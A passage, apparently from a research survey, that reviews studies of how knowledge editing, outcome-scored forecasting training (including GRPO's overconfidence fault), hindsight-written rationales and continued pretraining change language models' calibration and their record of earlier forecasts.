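If the ratio at the end is 0.2 for some other fact, the output for that fact receives a fifth of the edit.

MEMIT (2023) spreads thousands of edits over several layers and penalises changes to a large sample of other facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that penalty with a constraint. It collects the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions that these keys barely use. A matrix P keeps only the part of a proposed change Δ that acts on those directions, so adding ΔP to W leaves the outputs for the sampled facts almost unchanged. Within that limit, AlphaEdit computes the change that best fits the new facts, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

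AlphaEdit's constraint can weaken the edit. For a single new fact, its formula moves the layer's output only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to the target, where s is the squared length of the part of the new fact's key that lies in directions the keys of other facts don't use. If the new key closely resembles those keys, s is small and the output stays well short of the target.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit still lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts from 89.5% to 67.9%, so its protection is far from complete outside the sampled facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results but found that after 5,000 edits, all four models they tested ranked the new answer above the old one only 48% to 49%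 of the time, which is close to chance.

### What the standard tests miss

Editing benchmarks usually check whether the model gives the new answer to the original question and to paraphrases of it, and whether neighbouring facts stay intact. In CounterFact, a widely used benchmark, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer 90% and the old one 5% passes, and so does a model that gives them 2% and 1%. The success rate therefore contains almost no information about how confident the model is.

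The check on neighbouring facts also misses some of the damage. Suppose an edit makes the model say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. The benchmark's questions cover other subjects with the same relation, such as who founded Amazon. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) also asked other questions about Microsoft, and measured the probability that GPT-J gave to the inserted answer where that answer was wrong.

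| Example question | Before editing | After ROME | After MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% |

The inserted answer spread mostly to questions about the same subject, which is expected if those questions have similar keys. A question about the candidate's chances in October also shares its subject with the news of the victory, so the news could affect its answer in the same way. That error would be harder to notice, because 93% is a plausible answer to a question about October, while "Steve Jobs" is obviously wrong as an answer to a question about a date.

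A model that passes every check may still write badly. Suresh and Hariharan matched the published success rates, but their edited models produced incoherent text. They fixed one apparent fault in the text-generation code, but the text was still incoherent, so they could not tell whether the edits or the software caused the problem.

### Too confident and not confident enough

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured confidence in the inserted fact itself. They used five base models and the chat version of each, and made edits such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. Besides ROME, they tested MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight change, and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. They scored the original model on the old answer and the edited model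 on the new one, then subtracted accuracy from average confidence, so a negative result means underconfidence.

With ROME and paraphrased questions, this difference fell in all ten models on the dataset that includes the DiCaprio example, and it ended up negative in nine. Adding the difference back to the accuracy gives the average confidence, which makes the result easier to interpret. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the figures are:

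| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 12.5% | 9.4% | −3.1 |
| MEND | 38.2% | 36.9% | −1.3 |
| ROME | 67.3% | 51.6% | −15.7 |
| IKE | 84.6% | 68.8% | −15.8 |

Editing with ROME made the model more than five times as confident. It counts as underconfident only because its accuracy rose even further.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with the overwriting story. An edit might raise the probability of "Syria" to 52% on questions where it is the right answer and to 40% on questions where it is wrong. The first probability looks too low compared with the model's accuracy and the second is clearly too high, but the edit raised both.

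Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editors only need to make the new answer more probable than the others, so nothing pushes its probability higher. That is plausible for ROME but doesn't explain IKE, which shows the same gap without changing any weights. Part of the gap probably comes from the test. The inserted answer is correct on every question, so a model that always gives it would have to be 100% confident to count as calibrated. Confidence here is also the product of the answer's token probabilities. A model that gives each of three tokens a probability of 90% has a confidence of 73%, although it would get the answer right every time by always choosing the most likely token.

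The comparison with the unedited models is also unreliable in places. Both Qwen models scored zero before editing, so they could not have been underconfident, and any successful edit was likely to move them toward underconfidence.

Chat training tends to have the opposite effect. The chat versions were mostly more overconfident than the base models, and editing partly offset this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models when asked directly for their confidence. A chat model that has learned a new fact could therefore look well calibrated because two errors cancel out.

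The number of edits also affects a model's confidence. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws, and tested it with five-option questions. They then added unrelated edits and tracked the probability of the inserted answer.

| Number of edits | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
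| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 25% | 24% |
| 100 | 29% | 22% | 23% | 23% |

Guessing would give 20%, so three of the four methods left the model with little confidence in the new fact after 100 edits. In a separate test with 50 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit still picked the inserted answer 93% of the time. If the two tests used similar questions, its confidence was about 60 percentage points below its accuracy. Accumulated edits can explain the decline down each column, but not why the probability was at most 40% after a single edit. Hasegawa and colleagues also found underconfidence, and they didn't test accumulated edits.

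### Damage to facts that nobody edited

A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, as well as how confident to be in each fact. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing affects a model's ability to weigh evidence. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it 174 questions that the original model had answered confidently and correctly, all about subjects that none of the edits had mentioned.

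Each question came with a short passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or contradicted it. The contradicting passages contained a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. Anand took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. Its sign shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly.

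The main measure is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*. To calculate it, one sorts the model's decisions from most to least decisive and records the error rate among the most decisive ones as the share included grows to 100%. The area is roughly the average of these error rates, so lower is better. If one of four decisions is wrong, accuracy is 75% regardless of which one it is, but the area differs. If the wrong decision is the least decisive, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average about 6%. If it is the most decisive, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%.

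Any change to the weights might disturb this ordering, so Anand also added random noise to the same layers, matched in size to the edits in each layer. Further runs used stronger noise to test how much harm general damage would do. The edits used MEMIT or a cautious version of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small add-on matrices.

| Change to the model | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Perplexity (error in predicting text) | Rise in area |
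| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise of matching size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Strongest noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |

The MEMIT result is better evidence than the LoRA result that editing does a specific kind of damage, because MEMIT raised the area more than the strongest noise did while barely affecting perplexity. Anand treats the LoRA result as the cleanest because the exam score didn't change, but the model's perplexity tripled, and noise that raised perplexity by a similar amount produced most of the same rise in area.

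An ordinary calibration check would have missed the loss of discrimination, because the LoRA model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.296 to 0.299. A check for a general bias towards or against the passages would not have detected it reliably either. LoRA shifted the model against the passages and MEMIT shifted it slightly towards them, but the area rose by almost the same amount with both. The choice of method therefore affected the direction of the shift much more than it affected the loss of discrimination.

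The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the rise under LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. The edits preserved accuracy only on the exam. When each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after LoRA and to 45% after MEMIT.

AlphaEdit did worse than either, scoring 27.5% on the exam, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though all its edits counted as successful. Anand had used a fifth of the usual sample to estimate which directions other facts use, which may have weakened the method's protection of those facts. With larger batches of edits, the score was 57.5%. Suresh and Hariharan did not have this problem when they inserted 2,000 facts into a smaller Qwen model, but they did not run the exam on it.

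Learning election results might similarly change how the January model weighs the October polls. But Anand's questions have definite right answers, so the study doesn't show how far a 70% forecast would move.

### What a bare result leaves open

These experiments inserted facts about citizenship, company founders and the uses of a butter knife, which are not outcomes that anyone was forecasting. None of them measured how likely the model thought the new fact had been beforehand. Confidence in a fact is a current belief, so a model that is only 52% sure the candidate won has not necessarily kept its October forecast. It might still say that the victory had been almost certain.

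Most edits also insert a fact without the event that brought it about. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *EVEDIT* that this leaves the consequences undetermined. Suppose an edit states that Paris is near Tokyo. The model could keep its belief that Tokyo is in Japan and infer that Paris is there too, or keep its belief that Paris is in France and infer that Tokyo is in France. If it keeps both beliefs, they conflict with the edit, and if it keeps neither, it can't work out which country Paris is in. Liu and colleagues call the old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit the *deduction anchor*, and a bare fact does not specify them.

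They tested this by putting such statements in the prompts of unedited models. The models became less certain which country a city was in, and the drop appeared larger in models that reason better. Replacing bare facts with descriptions of events made Llama 2 7B more certain of its answers to related questions, though not necessarily more accurate.

"The candidate won" is also a bare fact, with no explanation of why. The October polls may have been accurate, they may have understated the candidate's support, or a scandal may have hurt the opponent in the last week. A polling error might give the model a reason to revise the 70% estimate, but a late scandal would not. News reports usually include some explanation, so a model trained on them has more information about the cause than a model edited to include only the result, though journalists write those explanations already knowing who won.

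Later methods can insert more context. AnyEdit (2025) handles passages of any length, so it could insert the story of a victory along with the result. Synthetic document finetuning could do the same. Neither method is designed to preserve the model's earlier probability for that result.

In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) note that raising the probability of one answer suppresses other plausible ones. Their method, SoftEdit, instead trains the model towards several answers with a target probability for each, for cases such as doctors disagreeing about a diagnosis. SoftEdit stores each edit separately and applies it only to similar questions. It also trains on prompts that state one of the answers, so that the model gives that answer in those cases. It calibrated answers better than existing editing methods across three language models and three models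 that also process images.

In principle, a developer could use SoftEdit to make the January model assign 70% to the candidate and 30% to the opponent when asked October's question. But the developer would have to supply those numbers, so the method could restore the earlier forecast only if someone had recorded it.

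## Training a model to forecast by scoring it against outcomes

In outcome-scored training, the developer supplies only the outcomes, not probabilities as in SoftEdit. This training improves the model's forecasts on new questions, but it can also erase the forecasts the model would previously have given on its training questions.

### One scoring rule with two best answers

Suppose that a group of events look alike to the model and that a fraction q of them happen. If the model always answers p, its average Brier score is

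q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so the model does best by stating the true frequency, as it does under the logarithmic score. With 70 wins in 100, an answer of 70% scores 0.21, answers of 60% and 80% both score 0.22, and 100% scores 0.30.

This changes if one particular election appears repeatedly in training and the model can recognise it. If the candidate won, the model's score is (1 − p)² every time, which is 0.09 for an answer of 70%, 0.005 for 93% and zero for 100%, so the best answer is the actual outcome.

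How quickly the model gets there depends on how much it learns about each event from each pass over the questions. As an illustration, let every pass move each forecast a tenth of the remaining distance to its outcome, again with 70 wins and 30 losses:

| Passes | Answer for events that happened | Answer for events that did not | Brier score on these questions | Average error as a report of the 70% forecast |
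| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0 points |
| 1 | 73% | 63% | 0.170 | 4 points |
| 5 | 82% | 41% | 0.073 | 17 points |
| 10 | 90% | 24% | 0.026 | 27 points |

Both effects can occur in one model. Suppose it was overconfident at first, giving 85% to events of this kind. Training on many of them moves its forecast to the correct 70%, which cuts its expected Brier score on new questions from 0.233 to 0.210 and its ECE from 0.15 to zero. If five passes have also left the memories in the table, it answers 82% or 41% when asked an old question again. A test on new questions would show perfect calibration but would not reveal the memories.

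The original 85% is lost in either case. Even a model with no memory of individual events would now answer 70% where it once answered 85%. The new answer is closer to what the evidence supported, but it doesn't accurately report the model's earlier forecast. The correction is the same whether or not the event happened, unlike a hindsight shift.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that rewards of this kind favour the best forecast the evidence allows. The proof assumes that the model's answer carries no information about the outcome beyond that evidence, so it does not cover a model that remembers the result from an earlier training pass. It also concerns the average over all the questions a developer might draw, whereas training uses a fixed list of questions whose answers never change.

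### Results on new questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

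| | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on about 100,000 more, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The first training run made a small model about as accurate as o1 and better calibrated. The model from the larger run was significantly more accurate than o1, though part of its advantage may come from combining seven answers. Market prices were far better forecasts than those of any of these models. Simulated bets based on the larger run's forecasts still returned about 10%, so those forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. Almost all of the return came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

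Turtel and colleagues took unusual care to prevent leakage. Every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved, so anything the model learned from training outcomes was already public. They kept only test questions that were originally due to close before they built the dataset. Otherwise the sample would favour events that had happened early, since "Will X happen by December?" can resolve in June only if X has happened. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose headlines contained later information.

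Turtel and colleagues showed the model each training question once, in date order. They warn that on further passes it overfits severely and "learns the future". This is the most direct description in this literature of the harm described in the second half of the scoring argument, but they give no figures for it and did not ask the trained model its old questions again.

*Future-as-Label*, from the same company, used the logarithmic score and a larger model. Turtel and colleagues found that training improved forecasts on 500 automatically generated questions as well as on Metaculus questions. On the generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and ECE from 0.17 to 0.06. The median of seven answers from the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.248, so repeated sampling does not explain the gain.

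This study also kept later articles out of its prompts, but it split the training and test sets by forecast date rather than resolution date. The training forecasts run to 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts start on 1 February. Some events took several weeks to resolve, so a few training outcomes may have come after the first test forecasts. The batch size and apparent number of training steps suggest that the model saw each training question once. The study reports no forecasts on those questions after training.

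Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned to questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster 8B, gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so higher is better. If the answer's true chance of being right is c, the average score is

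2cq − q²,

which is highest at q = c, where it equals c².

This score rewards honesty about confidence but gives little reason to attempt hard questions. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, an honest forecaster scores 0.01 on average, compared with zero for giving no real answer. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a right answer, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, but it does not depend on q, so the best probability to state stays the same. Rewarding only right answers, without scoring the probability, gave worse results than always stating zero confidence would have.

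Their questions came from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their own text. A second model rewrote these questions, and a text search removed the ones that still gave the answer away. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for such clues. To keep background articles from revealing the answer, they gave the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date, taken from fixed monthly archives.

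On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster 8B had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its calibration also improved on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, so training on outcomes can improve a model's calibration on tasks unrelated to forecasting. On one measure, training reduced contradictions between related forecasts by 15% overall but increased contradictions between forecasts for a question and its negation by 46%.

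Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on its 52,183 questions five times over, which Turtel and colleagues had advised against. The model improved on later questions, but that does not refute the warning. The main results all come from questions outside the training set, so they don't show how much the five passes changed the model's answers to the training questions. Chandak and colleagues also found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

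Pretraining may have exposed the model to some of these outcomes. Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff. When asked for one, it most often outputs October 2023 or June 2024, but its weights came out in April 2025, and OpenForecaster's training questions start in January 2024. The same problem may affect *Future-as-Label*, which used another Qwen3 model. If a model learned some of the outcomes in pretraining, the reward trains it to recall them when asked for a forecast, which could make its earlier uncertainty even harder to elicit.

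AlphaBet rules this out more firmly. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model searched a news archive that returned only articles published by the forecast date. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (This score adds up the squared errors over all the options in a question, so it runs from 0 to 2.) The model also picked the right option 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

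To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better, and it still scored 0.035 better with no articles. It could not have remembered the outcomes, because they came after its training, so this is good evidence that some of what it learned was better judgment. Part of the 0.035 might also come from knowledge of recent events that the model picked up during training and could legitimately use.

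AlphaBet forecasts each event on an average of nearly four dates, and training scores all of these forecasts against the same result. Using several dates improved the scores; a version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668. The model also receives several rewards based on the same result in a single pass, which gives it more chances to memorise that result. One variant recorded its probabilities and evidence in a notebook and reread them at the next date. The notebook preserves the last forecast outside the weights, but it did not improve the scores.

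One version of this training had mixed results. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on one benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765. They think it worsened because the method trains on articles chosen in advance, so the model later searched less for itself.

None of the four studies systematically compares forecasts on the training questions before and after training. There is therefore good support for Phillips's guess that such training improves judgment, but not for the guess that it also stores outcomes.

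### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

A proper scoring rule can still produce badly calibrated forecasts if the training algorithm changes the rewards. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, does this in its standard form. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. Each answer receives a reward, here the Brier score with its sign reversed.
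3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one. The result, called the *advantage*, is positive for answers that did better than average.
4. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
5. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

The fourth step causes the trouble. Suppose the model gives forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% for events of which 70% happen:

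| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average without division | Average with division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Training favours the correct forecast of 70%, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes it favour 80%. The three rewards have a standard deviation of 0.114 when the event does not happen and 0.049 when it does. Dividing by these numbers therefore gives cases where the event does not happen much less weight relative to cases where it does, even though the large penalty for a confident miss should keep the model cautious.

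The error then feeds on itself. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, the division pulls the model towards a distorted set of probabilities in which each outcome's weight is divided by the spread of rewards it produces. If the model's forecasts lie close together, this takes a simple form:

target odds = true odds × the model's current odds.

A model that forecasts 50% has odds of 1, so its target is the correct 70%. Once it forecasts 70%, its target is 84%, and once it forecasts 84%, its target is about 93%. The forecast doesn't settle until it reaches the highest probability the model can give.

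In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) discovered the fault and tested it in two settings. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model was a simple table of probabilities that could not distinguish between questions in the same category. After training with standard GRPO, it gave the lowest available probability to every category with a true rate below 50% and the highest to every category above 50%. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when trained without the division.

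The figure of 0.239 is about what such rounding should produce. The true rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so categories above 50% average about 75%, which is about 24 points below the 99% the model stated. The model was equally accurate with and without the division, with forecasts on the right side of 50% for 75% of questions.

In the second setting, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a group of others. On genes not seen in training, ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO, which divides by the spread, and 0.036 without the division. They measured both versions late in training, so stopping standard GRPO earlier might have harmed calibration less. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that do not divide by the spread, were also well calibrated.

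The models without the division had gone through the gene data about 15 times and still gave well-calibrated answers on new genes. Their answers for the training genes might have been much closer to 0% or 100%, but Bereket and Leskovec report only the answers for new genes.

The fault also appears in training on world events. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One overconfident forecast gave exactly zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance. In AlphaBet, keeping the division raised the Brier score from 0.673 to 0.763 with no significant change in accuracy. With more than two options, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift it towards the wrong option. All four forecasting studies leave the division out of their main models.

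This overconfidence can arise without any memory of the outcomes, though the two are easy to confuse. In the artificial experiment, the model's forecasts ended near 0 and 1 even though it could not store any single result. The two problems have different effects when the less likely outcome occurs. A model that has memorised outcomes lowers its 70% forecast for the 30 candidates who lost, whereas a model with the GRPO fault raises it for losers and winners alike.

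### Explanations written with the answer known

In outcome-scored training, the model writes its reasoning before anyone scores the forecast. Developers also finetune models on explanations written by another model, and those explanations can reveal the answer if the model that wrote them had access to it.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) measured one form of this in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*. They gave patients' case histories and correct diagnoses to an 8-billion-parameter "teacher" model and had it write out the reasoning. They then finetuned a smaller "student" model on 18,388 of these explanations and tested it on case histories alone.

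The student had nevertheless learned to write as if it had seen the answer. In 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, it named a disease as the "ground truth", and in 89.1% of those it named the wrong one. In about three quarters of those wrong cases, it then gave the same disease as its diagnosis. Its accuracy was 2.7% when it made such a false statement and 20.5% when it made no such statement.

That gap overstates the harm, because the student was probably more likely to make false statements about difficult cases. A better comparison is with a second student, trained on the same explanations after a text filter had removed the "ground truth" phrases. On the cases where the first student had made a false statement, the second was about 8 percentage points more accurate. Over all cases, the second student diagnosed 19.6% correctly, compared with 17.2% for the first and 15.5% for the teacher working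 without the answers.

The filter removed only explicit references. In one example from Singh and colleagues, it deleted a sentence naming the true diagnosis but left an earlier remark that the symptoms were "classic signs" of that disease. An explanation of the October polls written in January could have the same flaw without mentioning the victory. It might emphasize the polls that proved right and neglect the others, and a model trained on it would learn to sound more certain than the October evidence allowed. This flaw is hard to catch by reading the explanation because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a coherent argument does not guarantee that the conclusion came from it.

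Outcomes can affect which explanations a model is trained on, even if the explanations were written without knowledge of the outcomes. An older method, which *Future-as-Label* attributes to Halawi and colleagues, generates several explanations for each question and finetunes the model on those whose forecasts scored best. Suppose a team wins 70 of 100 games, and each game has three explanations, ending in forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% that the team will win. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring explanation for each game, they keep the 80% one after every win and the 60% one after every loss. They never keep the 70% explanation, although it was the right one, and the forecasts they keep average 74%.

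A safer approach is to use a teacher model whose training data ends before the outcomes occur. In a side experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on Grok-3-Mini's explanations for questions from January to March 2025, after Grok-3-Mini's reported cutoff of June 2024. They then trained the model further by scoring its forecasts against outcomes. It was more accurate than OpenForecaster and almost perfectly calibrated, though its Brier score was slightly worse.

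### Recording the expectation before the feedback

None of these methods keeps what the model expected. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, make that expectation part of the training. After the model attempts a task, but before anyone checks the result, the same model predicts whether the attempt will succeed. It can answer success, failure or uncertain. The training then compares this prediction with the result and gives extra weight to the attempts where the two disagree:

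new loss = (1 + α × surprise) × ordinary loss,

where surprise is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, a surprising attempt counts double.

They tested this on science questions and on tasks that require software tools, using OLMo-3-7B. Their main measure was how often the model failed when it had predicted success. Two controls put the extra weight on random attempts or on all failures. By the end of training, the failure rates were:

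| Extra weight on | Science questions | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random attempts | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Surprises, at three values of α | 20.9% to 24.9% | 33.6% to 38.2% |

Average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. On the science questions, weighting surprises clearly beat random weighting, but weighting all failures did nearly as well. On tool use, random weighting did about as well as two of the three settings. The evidence for weighting surprises in particular is therefore weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole.

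In longer tasks with a simulated user, the model's most common mistake was to predict failure and then succeed. With α = 1, the share of correct predictions rose from 83.5% to 87.8% under GRPO and from 62.8% to 81.9% under a different training method. With α = 2 under GRPO, the model drifted towards predicting failure almost every time. Its failure rate after predicting success was very low, but only because it rarely made that prediction.

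This resembles the memory design in psychology because it records an expectation before the result arrives. But the expectation is about the model's own performance and is too coarse to distinguish 70% from 93%, since both would count as "success". The training uses the expectation only as a weight. Zhang and colleagues do not train the model to recall its expectation or test whether it can.

Applying the same weighting to elections would introduce a new error. If a model correctly gives each of 100 similar candidates a 70% chance of winning, every candidate is favored, so all 30 losses count as surprises. With α = 1, each loss counts double, which makes 60 losses against 70 wins and lowers the best-scoring forecast from 70% to 54%. A surprise on a task with a definite right answer usually means that the model's confidence was misplaced, but a well-calibrated 70% forecast of an uncertain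 event should be followed by a surprise 30 times in 100, so training shouldn't treat those surprises as mistakes.

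## How calibration changes as a model is updated with news

Suppose a user also asks the January model about a different race, in March. This candidate has the kind of poll lead that the first candidate had in October, so a careful forecaster would again give 70%. The model has since trained on reports of hundreds of settled events, and it answers 85%. Learning so many outcomes may have changed how it judges events that are still open. This isn't a hindsight shift, because the March race has no outcome yet.

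The model could have reached 85% in at least three ways. Its information may be out of date, for instance if the lead has shrunk since its training text ended. Training may have made it more confident about everything, including unrelated subjects such as chemistry. Or training may have led it to overestimate how predictable events are. Articles written after an election tend to emphasize the evidence that pointed to the winner, so a model trained on thousands of them could come to treat a modest poll lead as nearly decisive.

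### How knowledge goes stale

*Temporal generalisation* is a model's performance on text or events from after its training data ends. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) measured it in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model writes from each day's news. They tested models from 2024 or earlier on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 64.7% at the start of that period to 50.7% at the end. On questions with four options, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

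The decline began before the cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions fell by an average of 4.2% per year before its cutoff and 18.5% per year after it, but on true-or-false questions it fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Across both question types and the five models with known cutoffs, the decline was faster after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons. Dai and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls before the cutoff because the training data contains less about recent events.

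Some of the measured decline comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers. This helped push Mixtral 8x7B down to 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024, well below chance. Refusals lower measured accuracy, but they aren't evidence of overconfidence. Missing facts don't fully explain the decline either. When the researchers supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still gradually fell as the articles became more recent.

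Dai and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a model can lose accuracy without becoming miscalibrated. Suppose that in October, the evidence gives one candidate in each of 100 March races a 70% chance of winning. By January, news has raised that chance to 90% in half of the races and lowered it to 50% in the other half. A model that still answers 70% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while one updated with the news scores 0.17, where lower is better. Both models are calibrated, because about 45 of the 50 candidates at 90% and 25 of the 50 at 50% will win, which makes 70 of the 100 overall. Stale knowledge produces overconfidence when a model treats its information as more recent than it is, for example by giving a lead five months before the vote the same weight as a lead on the eve of it.

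Stale knowledge has a direction, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) show in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained small models, each on web text from a single year, and tested every model on the other years. Their measure was

L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the error on year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others. The remaining error grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it was larger when a model trained on an earlier year had to predict a later one than in the reverse case. A likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, whereas nobody in 2015 could write about 2020.

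The error here is the negative logarithmic score for predicting each next word, so it rises both when a model's predictions are less informed and when they are overconfident. Changes in how the text was collected also contribute to the error. In 2017 the web archive behind all three datasets widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one dataset and tripled in the other two.

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks. Accuracy in one year predicted accuracy in the next with about a third less error than the average over all past years did. The same probably applies to calibration, so a developer who checked it on questions from 2023 should not assume the result still holds.

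### What an update gains and overwrites

The obvious remedy for stale knowledge is *continued pretraining*, further next-word training of an existing model on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on educational web pages, rather than news, dating from after each model's cutoff up to mid-2025. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle and on extra questions written from pages published after the new training text ended, so that text could not have reported the answers to the extra questions.

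The main measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model that nearly always answers "yes" gets a low score. The table shows how much macro-F1 changed.

| Model | Events before the original cutoff | Events after it | Events after the new text ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
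| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The events in the last column are most similar to the March race, because as far as the model could know, they were still undecided. Five of the six models improved on these events. Some of the changes are small compared with the variation from repeating the training, which moved scores by up to 0.015 for two of the models.

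On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, Gemma's macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only 0.04, which suggests that much of the gain came from a more even mix of "yes" and "no" answers rather than from better knowledge. That shift could still help a forecaster that leans too far toward one answer. Öncel and colleagues report only macro-F1 for events after the new text ends, so it's unclear how much of the gain on those events comes from the same shift.

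The paper also counts individual answers that changed. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, Llama 3.1 8B changed 16.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 14.2% from right to wrong. (For some other models, these counts imply larger gains than the paper's accuracy figures.) Across all training runs, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained.

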